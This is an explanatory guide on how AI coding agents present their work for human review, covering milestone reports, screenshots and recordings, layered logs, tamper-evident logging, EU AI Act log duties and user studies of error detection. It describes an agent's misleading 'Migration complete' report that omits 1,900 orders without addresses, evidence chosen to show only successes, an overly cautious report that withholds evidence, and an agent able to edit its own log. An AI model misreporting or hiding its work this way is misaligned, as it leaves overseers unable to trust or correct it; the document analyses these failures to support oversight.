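> **Check:** I counted the empty fields at 4:50 a.m., after my last change. I attach the query, its result and the full list of orders.
>
> **My choices:** The old system kept these addresses in a free-text note. I left the address field empty and kept the note, which may also contain gate codes or complaints. I used the 1,000 most recent orders for the trial move, so it didn't reveal the problem.
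>
> **Change of plan:** I went on to milestones 5 and 6 without meeting milestone 4.
>
> **Not done:** I haven't checked whether any of the 1,900 orders still needs delivering. I tested the shop's software with a new order, not with one of these.
>
> **Irreversible actions:** I took none. The old database is intact, but once new orders arrive in the new database, going back means moving those too.
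>
> **Decision needed before 8 a.m.:** Should the shop reopen on the new database while someone fills in the addresses, or stay on the old one until they are complete?

| First report | Second report | What changes for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| "Migration complete." | Five of six milestones reached, and milestone 4 missed | "Complete" describes the copying, but the decision depends on whether the orders are usable |
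| All 120,000 orders present | 118,100 complete, 1,900 without an address | Both counts are true, but only the second reveals the gap |
| Monthly totals match | Milestone 5 reached after the miss | Matching totals no longer look like proof that every order is complete |
| "I handled some formatting differences" | Address left empty, note kept | The manager learns how many orders this affects and can choose another solution |
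| The shop's software works | Tested with a new order only | The manager knows to try one of the 1,900 |
| No mention of delivery | Not yet checked | Someone can look for urgent orders before the shop opens |
| No mention of going back | Possible now, harder after reopening | The manager knows why the decision can't wait |
| "You can reopen at 8 a.m." | A question with two options | The manager makes the decision instead of the agent |

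The second report takes about a minute to read. Almost every sentence in the first report is accurate, so a reviewer who looked only for false statements might object only to "handled". Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents just for avoiding false claims encourages them to leave things out. Such rewards could also make agents too cautious. A report that said only "I can't confirm that the migration succeeded" would contain no false claim, but it would omit the evidence for five milestones and leave the manager to repeat the checks before 8 a.m.

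## Screenshots, recordings and other visual evidence

For milestone 6 of the order move, the agent made the required screen recording. It shows a test order going through the shop's software, appearing in a search and being refunded. A viewer would probably conclude that the new database was fine, because the test order has a complete address and none of the 1,900 faulty orders appears on screen.

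### What each medium can establish

| Medium | What it can establish | What it leaves open | In the order move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | What the screen displayed at one moment | What happened before and after, and whether the buttons work | One order has an address, but the next may not |
| Recording | That one series of actions worked once | Every other series of actions | A new order goes through, but an old one may fail |
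| Code comparison | Which lines the agent added, changed or removed | Whether the program works | The address field is now optional, but nobody knows how many orders that affects |
| Chart | A pattern in the data that somebody chose to plot | The data they left out | Monthly totals match, with or without addresses |
| Test output | That the program passed the tests that ran | Anything the tests don't cover | The test order passes, and no test covers older orders |

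A recording is better for proving that a fault exists than for proving that there are none, because a video of one successful refund doesn't show that other refunds work. Warp's *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings*, a guide to a coding product, describes reproducing a reported bug as one of the best uses of video.

Combining several kinds of evidence can help. *From Review to Reuse* (2026), a study with 20 participants, found that people who checked only an agent's output judged its work correctly in 1 of 10 sessions. Those who also inspected a display of its steps did so in 4 of 8, though both samples are very small.

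Programmers were attaching pictures to their work long before agents did. In *An Empirical Study of Visual Artifacts in Pull Request Descriptions*, Hao, Tian and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,113 images, animations and videos that human developers had added to proposed code changes. Developers mostly matched the medium to the content. Of the videos, 80% showed the interface during or after a user's action, such as a click, compared with 37% of the images. At most about 16% of the material showed the program before the change, so reviewers often had nothing to compare the new version with.

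Hao and colleagues also compared 891 changes that had pictures with 1,782 that didn't, matched by project, type and size. Reviewers wrote 43% more comments on the changes with pictures, and a larger share of those comments concerned how the program looked or behaved (6.4% against 3.3%). Developers also corrected something visible after review more often (4.7% against 1.2%). The matching didn't account for whether a change affected the interface, which could explain much of the extra attention, but the study offers some support for using pictures to direct scrutiny. It doesn't support using them to save time, since the time until a change was accepted didn't differ significantly.

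### Google Antigravity's Artifacts

Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents, relies heavily on visual evidence. In its launch post, Google (2025) argued that people need to trust an agent before they delegate to it, but that scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious. Antigravity's agents therefore produce what Google calls Artifacts, which people can check "at a glance".

Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* goes through the process with a small to-do list application:

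1. The agent writes an implementation plan, which covers the technology it intends to use and the changes it proposes. The user can comment on the plan or click "Proceed".
2. The agent turns the plan into a task list and follows it.
3. As it writes code, the agent presents the changes for the user to accept, reject or comment on.
4. The agent starts the application and may open it in a browser to add and edit a few tasks.
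5. It writes a walkthrough, a closing summary of what it did to check the application, which can include a screenshot or a browser recording.

Users comment on these items much as they would on a shared document. In the tutorial, a user comments "Change the blue theme to orange theme" on the walkthrough, and the agent changes the colours, checks the result and updates the walkthrough. Users can also select part of an image and comment on just that part, according to AI Engineer's *Defying Gravity* (2025), a write-up of a talk by Kevin Hou, who led product engineering for Antigravity.

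The agent keeps working while it takes in comments. This works for a request to change a colour, but a comment can't replace a checkpoint. If the shop's manager wrote "don't delete the old records" on a screenshot, the agent might delete them before it dealt with the comment.

In another tutorial, Google goes further and says that Artifacts "solve the trust gap", because developers used to have to read the code to verify a fix and the agent now produces something to prove it. This is a good argument for visible changes, since a misplaced button is obvious in a screenshot and very hard to find in 400 tool calls. But Artifacts also include plans, which describe intentions, and ticked task lists and written walkthroughs, which have all the weaknesses of an agent's other reports about its own work. Only the screenshots, recordings and code changes let the user look at the work itself. Google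 gives no measurements of how many mistakes people catch with Artifacts or with logs.

The agent decides whether an Artifact is worth making and what form it takes, and Google's tutorial lists most Artifacts as things the agent "might" produce, so a user can't count on getting a recording. AI Engineer's *How Google DeepMind Runs Agents at Scale* (2026) describes a live demonstration in which a presenter expected a final video of a game the agent had built. The agent opened the browser and tried to work out the controls, but according to the write-up, the demonstration never established that the video arrived.

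### When other products record, and who chooses

Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, records its tests after it submits a change. The agent first picks the most important path through the application and sends the user a short test plan, which the user can correct. Once the change has passed its automated checks and no review comments remain open, the agent records itself following the plan.

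Cursor's cloud agents record video while they test their work on their own virtual machines. Ma explains in *What we’ve learned building cloud agents* that a specialised subagent operates the screen and makes the recording, but the main agent decides when to call it. ZoellaB asked in *Cursor iOS doesn’t create demo videos* why a finished task had no video, and was told that cloud agents don't always record one and do so more reliably when asked. A standing instruction in the project's files can require a video every time.

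| Product | When the agent records | Who chooses what to show |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | While testing in a browser, usually after coding | The agent |
| Devin | After submitting the change | The agent, from a plan the user sees first |
| Cursor | While testing its work | The agent, unless the user asks for something specific |
| Warp | While operating the application | The agent, unless the user asks for something specific |

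Devin makes its recording late, so the recording is more likely to show the version under review than one made during the work. An earlier recording can help the agent find mistakes, but it goes out of date as soon as the agent changes the code again.

Cognition says it wants a reviewer to watch the video, think "yep, it works" and accept the change. A video made for that purpose will tend to show the program at its best. Cognition recommends ordinary test suites for thorough coverage.

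### What game-playing agents taught about choosing clips

Researchers studied how to choose clips of an agent's behaviour well before coding agents made videos. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) wanted to help people judge agents that played a version of Pac-Man. Watching whole games takes too long, so their algorithm selected the moments when the choice of move mattered most.

The agents in the study estimated how many points they would go on to score after each possible move. This estimate is written *Q*(*s*, *a*), where *s* is the situation and *a* is the move. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best and worst moves:

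*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Suppose a ghost is right next to Pac-Man. If fleeing is worth 900 points and staying is worth 100, the importance is 800. In an empty corridor, the two directions might be worth 820 and 800, so the importance is only 20. The algorithm kept the five most important moments from 50 simulated games and turned each into a clip of 40 game steps, so viewers could see what happened before and after the moment.

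Amir and Amir trained three agents of different quality and asked 40 people to watch clips of two agents at a time and choose which one should play for them. The odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times higher with the selected clips than with clips from the start of a game, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. The opening clips misled people most when the two agents differed most, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early.

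A second version of the algorithm limited near-identical moments in the summary. It helped 48 new participants choose between the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart. Many participants explained their choice by pointing to a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker one, which a summary showing only successes would have left out. Amir and Amir draw the same contrast with sports scouting videos, which often show only a player's best moments.

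People's confidence didn't reliably follow their accuracy. The researchers suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it omits. Importance also depended on the agent's own estimates, which is a weakness because a poor agent may not recognise a dangerous moment.

Video isn't always the better format. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared HIGHLIGHTS videos with summaries written by a language model. About three-quarters of the 192 participants preferred the text, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how well they matched a summary to the right agent.

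These studies tested whether people could judge an agent's general ability, which differs from checking one finished piece of work. But the same principle for choosing clips applies. The shop's manager would learn more from a ten-second clip of a faulty order than from ten minutes of orders that were unlikely to fail.

### Failures and remedies

A screenshot can mislead if the agent takes it too early. Many web pages display their layout first and fill in the data a moment later. If the shop's agent captures the list of incomplete orders before the data loads, the list will be empty, just as it would be if every order were complete. The agent should wait for something specific, such as the total at the foot of the list, before it takes the screenshot. A test format from Cognition lets users give each step an expected result and a waiting time. Relying on the expected result is safer, because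 a slow page can take longer than any fixed wait. A live page, like those Zhang and colleagues used in HANSEL, also avoids the problem, although its contents may have changed since the agent saw them.

A recording can show only the successful path. *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, by Nelle and Robbins, describes an agent that built a label for the number of errors in a file. The agent tested one file with errors and one without, but the video, as they describe it, shows the file without errors. The user can prevent this by naming the cases to record. One of Warp's sample requests is for a demonstration with a new setting switched off and then on. The shop's manager didn't know about the missing addresses when writing the brief, but could still have asked for "one order that passed every check and one that failed, if there are any".

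A caption should state the version shown and any temporary changes made for the test. In another of Nelle and Robbins's examples, the agent bypassed a switch that restricted access to a new page, tested the page, and restored the switch before submitting its work. That is a reasonable way to test, but a video made with the switch bypassed can't show whether ordinary users can reach the page.

An agent under review has less freedom to choose its evidence when the user specifies the test, and less still when software captures the evidence automatically. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for security analysts at a university. Whenever the assistant looks something up, ordinary software opens the corresponding page and takes a screenshot, so the model can't capture only the results that support its conclusion, though it still chooses what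 to look up. Analysts reused the assistant's output in more than 90% of the cases they closed with it, which doesn't prove that the output was right. The researchers attribute the reuse largely to how easily analysts could verify the output.

Sometimes the promised evidence doesn't exist or never reaches the user. In the forum thread *Cursor cloud agents do not post their screenshots or videos to PR*, a user reports that agents claimed to have made a recording but never attached it, or left a broken link. Software can check that every attachment opens before sending the report.

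Nelle and Robbins also mention an agent that spent 45 minutes testing a documentation site, and few people would watch a recording that long. Warp cuts the periods when the agent is thinking or waiting. Cognition's Devin shortens idle time, zooms in on clicks, and adds text labels where the video slows down. Labels should direct the viewer's attention without stating a conclusion. One of Cognition's example labels, "Feature confirmed working", states what the viewer is supposed to judge. "The refund appears here" would be better.

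Editing also removes information. If an order page takes 40 seconds to load and the software cuts the wait, the page looks fast. A clock in the corner of the video would show the cut. Size limits can be worse, because a recording made with a tool from Software Mansion loses its beginning, without warning, once it exceeds 2 GB. A separate short recording for each milestone avoids this limit and is easier to watch.

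**Privacy.** A recording of the shop's database could expose customers' names, addresses and complaints to anyone who receives the report. According to Cursor's *Capabilities*, users can place recordings in change descriptions on GitHub, but anyone with the web address can then view them without logging in. Users can also limit a shared video to their team, according to a reply to Anthony_Sadarangani in *Sharing Demo Recordings*. Warp records only the agent's isolated environment and shows "typing…" instead of keystrokes, but text on the page itself may still be legible. The safest remedy is to record with invented customers. If real records are necessary, the agent can crop the image to the relevant field and the manager can restrict who sees it.

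Screenshots can exclude people who use screen readers, which convert text into speech or braille and may get nothing useful from a picture of text. Nearly a quarter of the images that Hao and colleagues labelled showed text such as logs, code or error messages, which the developers could often have pasted in directly. Other images need a description of what matters. "Screenshot of an order" is too vague, while "Order 48211: price and customer present, delivery address empty" gives the listener the fact that a sighted reader would look for. For video, the testing product TesterArmy synchronises a written list of steps with the recording. If each step also includes its result, people can follow the whole test without seeing the video, and a sighted manager can find a failed refund without watching the rest.

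## Keeping the full log within reach

A manager who doubts a claim in the agent's 7 a.m. report can follow the link to its evidence, but links only help with claims the manager already questions. To find out what else the agent decided overnight, the manager has to browse the log, which is hard when it lists 400 tool calls in chronological order.

### Result, decision, action

One solution is to arrange the record in layers, with a short account on top and more detail underneath. Designers call this progressive disclosure. For the missing addresses, the layers could look like this:

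| Layer | What the reader wants to know | In the order move |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Did the agent reach the milestone? | "Milestone 4 missed: 1,900 orders have no delivery address" |
| Decision | What did the agent choose, and what did it pass over? | "Left the field empty. Passed over: copying the whole note into it" |
| Action | What did the agent do? | "3:25 a.m.: third attempt to extract addresses from the notes" |
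| Raw record | What exactly went in and came back? | The script, its full output and the notes it read |

The decision layer is easy to leave out because a log of actions doesn't include everything the agent decided. An agent may drop an idea without making a tool call. Other decisions are spread over dozens of calls. If a product offers only a summary and a log, the reader has to piece the decisions together.

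Each line should tell readers enough to decide whether to open it. Readers have to open "Ran 3 scripts" to learn whether it matters, but many can stop after reading "Tried 3 ways to extract the addresses, none reliable".

The top layer should include any failed check and the exact action that a person has to approve. Claude Code keeps a list of recently blocked tool calls that users can still approve. According to Anthropic's changelog (2026), since 30 October 2026 it has rejected the approval when the user can't read the whole call, even if only because the window is too short.

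### Choosing the default layer

Many people never look beyond the layer they see first, so that layer determines what most readers know about a run. Suh and colleagues report that when six researchers used Atlas, the workspace for reviewing long runs, for about a week, most of them stayed in its chat and didn't discover its other views on their own.

The best default depends mainly on what the reader can still change. In the first minute of a run, it helps a developer to see which files the agent is reading, because they can stop it before it spends an hour on the wrong part of a project. The next morning, those file names are clutter, and the results and open decisions should come first. Higher stakes or a less reliable agent justify more detail.

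A product also has to decide how long a reader's choice of view lasts. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*, a planning document for the coding agent Qwen Code, compares two approaches. Claude Code starts with the compact view, and switching to the detailed view lasts only until the session ends. Qwen Code starts with the detailed view and saves the user's preference. A temporary switch suits someone who wants to check one thing, but a saved preference is better for a developer who needs file names every day.

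### When Claude Code hid the file names

In early 2026, Anthropic learned how much a default matters. Claude Code used to list the files it read, but version 2.1.20 replaced their names with lines such as "Read 3 files". On 11 February, WXLCKNO (2026) posted *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down* on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing there as bcherny, defended the change. He said that at launch the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before it went wrong, but that it now often ran for minutes, hours or days, and users complained that the output overwhelmed them. A terminal, the text window the program runs in, has little room and only one font size, so it can't make important lines stand out as a web page can. Anthropic's staff had tried the new display for over a month, and Cherny said most users preferred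 it, though he gave no figures. He also accepted that the company had "missed the mark for a subset of our users".

In their replies to bcherny, developers gave several reasons for wanting the names back:

- **Early correction.** A chief technology officer worked on a large codebase in which files about "payment" could belong to unrelated parts of the business. He wanted to see what the agent read in the first three seconds. Once he knew it was in the right place, he moved on to other work.
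- **Cost.** One user now had to wait for the finished code changes, by which time the agent had spent $5 to $10. Another had often saved thousands of tokens by interrupting an agent that was reading the wrong files.
- **Security.** A third user had seen Claude Code read a file of SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and had reported it to Anthropic. Without the file name, he wouldn't have known the extent of the problem.
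- **Accessibility.** A screen-reader user, who runs technology at an accessibility company, pointed out that sighted people can skim past text they don't need, but he has to listen to it line by line. He wrote: "The text is either spoken to me or it doesn't exist."

Another user objected to the security argument, saying that nobody is safe if their protection depends on spotting one line in a stream of output, since an agent could also send a key away inside an innocent-looking test. The objection is right about prevention, which requires limits on what the agent can open. But people also need to discover breaches that the limits didn't stop, and a visible file name gives them a chance to notice one. An automatic alert for sensitive files would be more dependable.

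Several users also asked what anyone could do with the number of files. Cherny answered that it was a balance and the team didn't want to hide everything. The count shows that the agent is active but not whether it is on the right track, because three relevant files and three irrelevant ones produce the same line.

### Why a single switch satisfied nobody

Claude Code already had a verbose mode for people who wanted more detail. In January, before the dispute, *Verbose mode* (cboone, 2026) recommended it because it showed the model's full thinking, which made it easier to notice when the agent was going astray. But that was far more than a file name, and the screen-reader user described his choice as "no information" or "all information", with no useful option in between any more.

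Anthropic responded by changing verbose mode to show file names and search patterns. A keyboard shortcut, Ctrl+O, opened the thinking and the output of subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts. This restored the middle level of detail, but the name "verbose" still suggested full output. Some users who wanted only names refused to try the mode because of what it was called, while others had relied on the old version. One had scripts that saved the verbose output as a log and would have to rewrite them. When asked, bcherny agreed that a new name would have been better "in hindsight".

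The three groups wanted different kinds of information. The technology officer wanted to see file names for a few seconds, cboone wanted the reasoning, and the script's owner wanted a stable record that a machine could read. A single setting for the amount of detail can't meet all these needs, however many levels it has. One user proposed separate settings for thoughts, files, commands and subagents. That would help experts, but most people never change such settings, so the default display would still need a useful line. "Read checkout.py, tax.py and 1 more" is barely longer than "Read 3 files" and would have resolved most of the complaints.

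The argument also led to new software. Sawers (2026) reports in *Claude Code hid file-access data* that an open-source tool for observing the agent appeared within days.

Claude Code has kept a compact view as its default. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* reference says that calls to connected services collapse to lines such as "Called slack 3 times". Ctrl+O opens a transcript viewer, Ctrl+E then shows all the content, and another key copies the conversation to a file that the user can search. Users can also choose which view the program starts in. According to Anthropic's *Week 14 · March 30* (2026), the company also turned off summaries of the model's thinking by default that spring, with a setting to restore them.

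A screen reader mode followed in July. It replaces boxes and animations with plain lines in reading order. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code CLI with a screen reader* explains that each line begins with a label, such as "tool:" for the agent's actions, so users can search for the next action or jump between turns. A bell rings when the agent finishes or needs an answer. Users have to turn the mode on, and Anthropic lists some gaps, such as background sessions that can't be scrolled back in the usual way. The labels help users find a line faster, but users still need that line to include the file name.

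A newer option, "You should know", has a second agent reread the conversation from time to time and look for one thing the user may have missed, such as a trade-off that Claude made without mentioning it. The user sees a short note and can ask for more. The option is off by default, and Anthropic notes that each check adds to the cost. The second agent uses the same model as the first and has no tools, so it can point to a doubtful decision in the log but can't test whether the result is right.

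### Three interfaces for reading a log

Researchers have built interfaces that organise the full log instead of shortening it. Of three such interfaces from 2026, one organises the log by type of information, one by action and one by decision.

**AgentGUI** is for people who run several agents at once. Its dashboard shows each agent at a desk in a cartoon office. Clicking a desk opens four views of that agent's run: a feed that separates reasoning from tool calls, a timeline of how long each activity took, a list of token use per call, and a stream of commands and code. Someone who wants to know why a run took six hours can go straight to the timeline.

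Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, tested whether this helps people find things. Eight participants each looked at two runs, one in AgentGUI and one in the agent's existing dashboard, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each. In one task, the agent had trained an image classifier, and in the other it had improved a prompt for medical questions. Participants took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, or 38% less time. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, although one person's score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for about a third of that gap.

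The time savings were clearest for questions about how long activities took and which files the agent had produced. AgentGUI has a dedicated view for these questions. The quiz guided participants to the relevant information in both interfaces, so the study measures how fast people can look something up once they know where to find it.

**VibeTrace** draws a run as a flow chart. Each card covers one part of the task and contains a chain of actions, with icons for their types. Longer actions have larger symbols, and failures are red. Clicking any action opens the matching place in the conversation. If the user returns to an earlier step and redirects the agent, the old path stays on the chart beside the new one.

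Before building the chart in *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. The users questioned the reliability of agent-written summaries and preferred a display based on actions that software had observed, so the researchers built the chart from recorded events.

In the main comparison, 20 people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real coding sessions, five with VibeTrace and five with the original log. The questions asked what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. People answered 95 of 100 questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76 of 100 with the log. They took an average of 44.0 seconds per question with VibeTrace, compared with 99.7 seconds with the log.

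One user used the chart on his own project, in which he had asked an agent to compare two techniques and present the result as a web page. Three red marks appeared on one branch. The first appeared because a search service had temporarily refused requests, and he ignored it because later searches had worked. The other two led him to discover that the page was missing because the agent had no permission to write files.

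However, red marks only help with failures the software can recognise. A silent defect, such as the merged father and son in the library example, would look like any other action. The experiment also used only excerpts from sessions, and a chart of several hundred actions may be harder to read.

**Atlas** presents the agent's work as a tree of decisions. The user's goal is the root, each step the agent took is a node, and branches show paths it pursued, deferred or ruled out, with a reason for each path it closed. Each step has a card listing the papers, experiments or findings it produced and how the step was meant to serve the goal. Readers can move from a finding to the decision behind it and back. They can also arrange the results in six ways, including a table, a timeline and a graph of how they depend on one another.

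Suh and colleagues had 14 researchers submit two research questions each, then ran an agent on each question for about 84 minutes. An average run produced 170 items. It contained 22 options the agent deferred and 6 it ruled out, compared with 16 steps it took. Participants had 20 minutes to review each run, one in Atlas and the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat and a file viewer.

The 14 participants rated Atlas much higher than the ordinary workspace for understanding what the agent had decided and why (median 6.0 versus 3.8), and all of them preferred it for that purpose. Median workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. Eight people treated the paths not taken as a list of things to try next. Three preferred the ordinary workspace for keeping their place, mostly because they were still learning Atlas.

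The ordinary workspace contained the same information, including every path the agent had dropped, but participants struggled to find it in the running text. A complete log is therefore not enough to make an agent's decisions visible. The tree also has limits. A recorded reason is still the agent's own account of its choice, and two people in the week-long trial looked for fuller reasoning behind a branch and didn't find it.

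| Interface | Participants | Measured performance | Participants' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI | 8 | 90 against 145 seconds a question; 93% against 80% correct | Less mental demand, effort and frustration |
| VibeTrace | 20 | 44.0 against 99.7 seconds a question; 95% against 76% correct | None in this comparison; 8 other people rated its usability at 85.9 out of 100 |
| Atlas | 14 | None | Decisions clearer, workload lower |

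The times can't be compared across rows, because the runs, questions and original logs all differed. The ratings for Atlas also don't show that its users understood the runs better, because people can feel well informed and be wrong, as some of HANSEL's users were.

AgentGUI and VibeTrace have the better evidence, but it covers an easier task. In the timed comparisons, participants received a question and knew that the log contained the answer. The shop's manager has to think of the question first. People did that when they used VibeTrace and Atlas for their own work, but the researchers didn't measure how many problems these users found or missed. The most telling result is a single case from the week-long trial of Atlas, but it is the kind of discovery people keep a log for. One user had gathered from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the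 agent had never obtained the intended dataset.

### What to store

None of these interfaces can show something that the software didn't save. In VibeTrace, Yan and colleagues define a run as a series of events, each with five parts:

*e*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ)

Here *a* is the action, *s* the state of the work when the agent took it, *o* the output, *t* the time and *r* the state afterwards. For the check on the order database, *a* is the query that counted empty address fields, *o* is the result, 1,900, and *t* is 4:50 a.m. The states *s* and *r* identify the version of the database. Without them, nobody could tell later whether the query ran on the final data.

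| What to keep | What someone may ask later | How it can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| The original result of each tool call | Did the query really return 1,900? | The log contains only a summary or a preview |
| The time of each action | Did the check come after the last change? | The software keeps the order but not the times |
| Versions of the model, the agent software, the instructions and the data | Would the same run go the same way now? | The software updates itself |
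| Abandoned paths | What did the agent try first? | The user goes back to an earlier step |
| Approvals and corrections | Who allowed this? | The manager gave the answer by phone |

Anthropic explains that when a tool returned more text than Claude Code's limit allowed, the program saved the text in a separate file and gave the model a reference to it. This leaves room in the model's context, but anyone who archives the conversation without those files will have only the references, not the text.

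The conversation on screen is also an unreliable record. According to Anthropic, after a user rewinds a Claude Code session, the screen can show less than the transcript on disk. The scripts that broke when verbose mode changed had saved output formatted for people to read. A log that has to last should come from the underlying structured events, which layout changes don't affect.

Some logs are lost because of where they are stored. In November 2026, Anthropic stopped uploading debug logs from sessions that companies run on their own machines. Anthropic notes that the log of a failed session now stays on the machine unless a setting removes it, so a company that deletes its machines after each job has to copy the log first. The third-party notes *Claude settings* describe an option that stops the program from saving transcripts of non-interactive runs, where transcripts matter most because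 nobody is watching.

The agent also shouldn't be able to edit its own log. An agent that can run commands under the user's account can usually change any file the user can, including a log stored there. It could damage the log deliberately, or by accident while deleting old files. The simplest protection is to have the software that carries out the tool calls send each event to storage that the agent has no password for, where programs can add entries but not change them.

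A chain of fingerprints makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code that changes completely if a single character does. For each event, the software calculates

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

where *H* is the hash function and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the code for the previous event. If someone changes event 212 of 400, its code no longer matches, and neither do the 188 codes after it. An agent with full access could recalculate all of them, so the latest code has to go somewhere else at regular intervals, such as an email to the manager. The chain proves only that nobody changed the log after that. It can't reveal an event that the software never recorded.

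### What the EU AI Act requires

Some organisations have a legal duty to keep logs. Three articles of the European Union's AI Act cover this:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their name | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |
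| 26 | Deployers, who use a system in their work | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education or border control, with some exceptions. It also treats AI as high-risk in products that already need safety approval under EU law, such as medical devices and lifts. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but the agent moving the shop's orders and most coding agents would not.

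The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the first group and 2 August 2027 for the second. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Anyone planning around these dates should check the text in force.

Article 12 requires less than the list of things worth storing. The log has to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a minimum list of what to log, which includes the times of each use and the people who verified the result. The three articles don't require a full record of every tool result or a log that the system can't alter. A provider could therefore meet the logging duty and still be unable to reconstruct why an agent made a particular choice.

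Six months is a minimum, and the right period depends on the system's purpose. Other laws can change it, particularly those on data protection.

### Privacy and storage

A full log of the order move could contain the name, address and complaints of every customer whose record the agent read. It may also contain passwords that a tool printed. The company would then have a second copy of its customer data, probably less well protected than the first. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it, so they can't lawfully keep everything by default in case it proves useful.

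Removing personal details before saving the log reduces the danger, but it can destroy evidence. If software replaces every address with "[removed]", nobody can check later whether the agent copied the right one. The shop could keep a redacted log for everyday reading and an encrypted original that only two people can open and that the software deletes after a set period. Passwords and keys should appear in neither, because no reviewer needs them.

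Deleting the originals would normally break the chain of fingerprints, so the software can store each tool result separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain. Deleting a result then leaves the chain intact. A short entry such as a postcode needs a random number added before hashing, because otherwise somebody could hash every postcode until one matched the fingerprint. The software deletes that number along with the result.

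Text takes up little space. If each of the 400 tool calls returned 20 kilobytes, about ten pages, the run would take up 8 megabytes. A six-hour screen recording at a modest 2 megabits a second would take up 5.4 gigabytes, nearly 700 times as much. An agent can also fill a disk by accident, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code stops any background command whose output exceeds 5 gigabytes. To save space, the shop could delete the long recording within days, keep a short clip for each milestone, and hold the text until the month's accounts are closed and customers have had time to complain about missing parcels.

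## Whether readers catch mistakes with each format

A manager who has a clear report, a recording and a complete log can still accept a faulty database. Many studies of agent interfaces measure how fast people find information or how much they like a format, but fewer measure whether they notice that the agent's result is wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent works in a web browser. Magentic-UI lists the steps of the plan, the actions under each step, a summary of each group of actions and a final answer, with screenshots alongside.

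### Small errors in a list of steps

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, so they had to leave each one and come back to it. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

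The one person who got the pizza order wrong had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log showed that the agent had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser held only two.

The aquarium task concerned two adults and two children who planned four visits in a year. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of them noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where the aquarium is. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

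The researchers accepted the agent's default choices as correct unless a participant had asked for something else. Even so, what counted as correct depended partly on the participant's preferences. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation. One of the three also saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that was "probably good enough".

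Some people also saw a warning sign and ignored it. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The table shows that people can miss an error even with the list of steps in front of them. It doesn't measure how often such agents fail, because the researchers had picked tasks that sometimes caused errors.

### A flowchart, a cited summary and a checklist

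The researchers then made three shorter formats by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The cited summary explained the answer in a paragraph, with links from its key phrases to screenshots. The third format listed requirements and assumptions. A requirement is a condition that the answer has to meet, which people can usually write down before the run. An assumption is a choice the agent made along the way that affects the answer. For the order move, such a list might read:

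> **Requirements**
> ✓ All 120,000 order numbers appear exactly once.
> ✗ Every order has all its required fields.
>
> **Assumptions**
> The 1,000 most recent orders are typical of the rest.
> None of the 1,900 orders without an address is still waiting for delivery.

Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the opening study, judged finished answers to nine questions, three in each format. Two of the three answers in each format were wrong. Participants could call an answer correct or incorrect, or say they had too little information to tell. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

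| Format | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time, wrong answers | Average time, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 427 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 294 seconds | 574 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 542 seconds | 492 seconds |

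People were most accurate with the requirements and assumptions format, but they also took longest, at 525 seconds per answer overall compared with about 390 for each of the other formats. They went back to the original log eight times with this format, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited summary, and this extra reading may explain some of the higher accuracy. The times include thinking aloud and typing a reason, so they overstate how long a silent reader would need.

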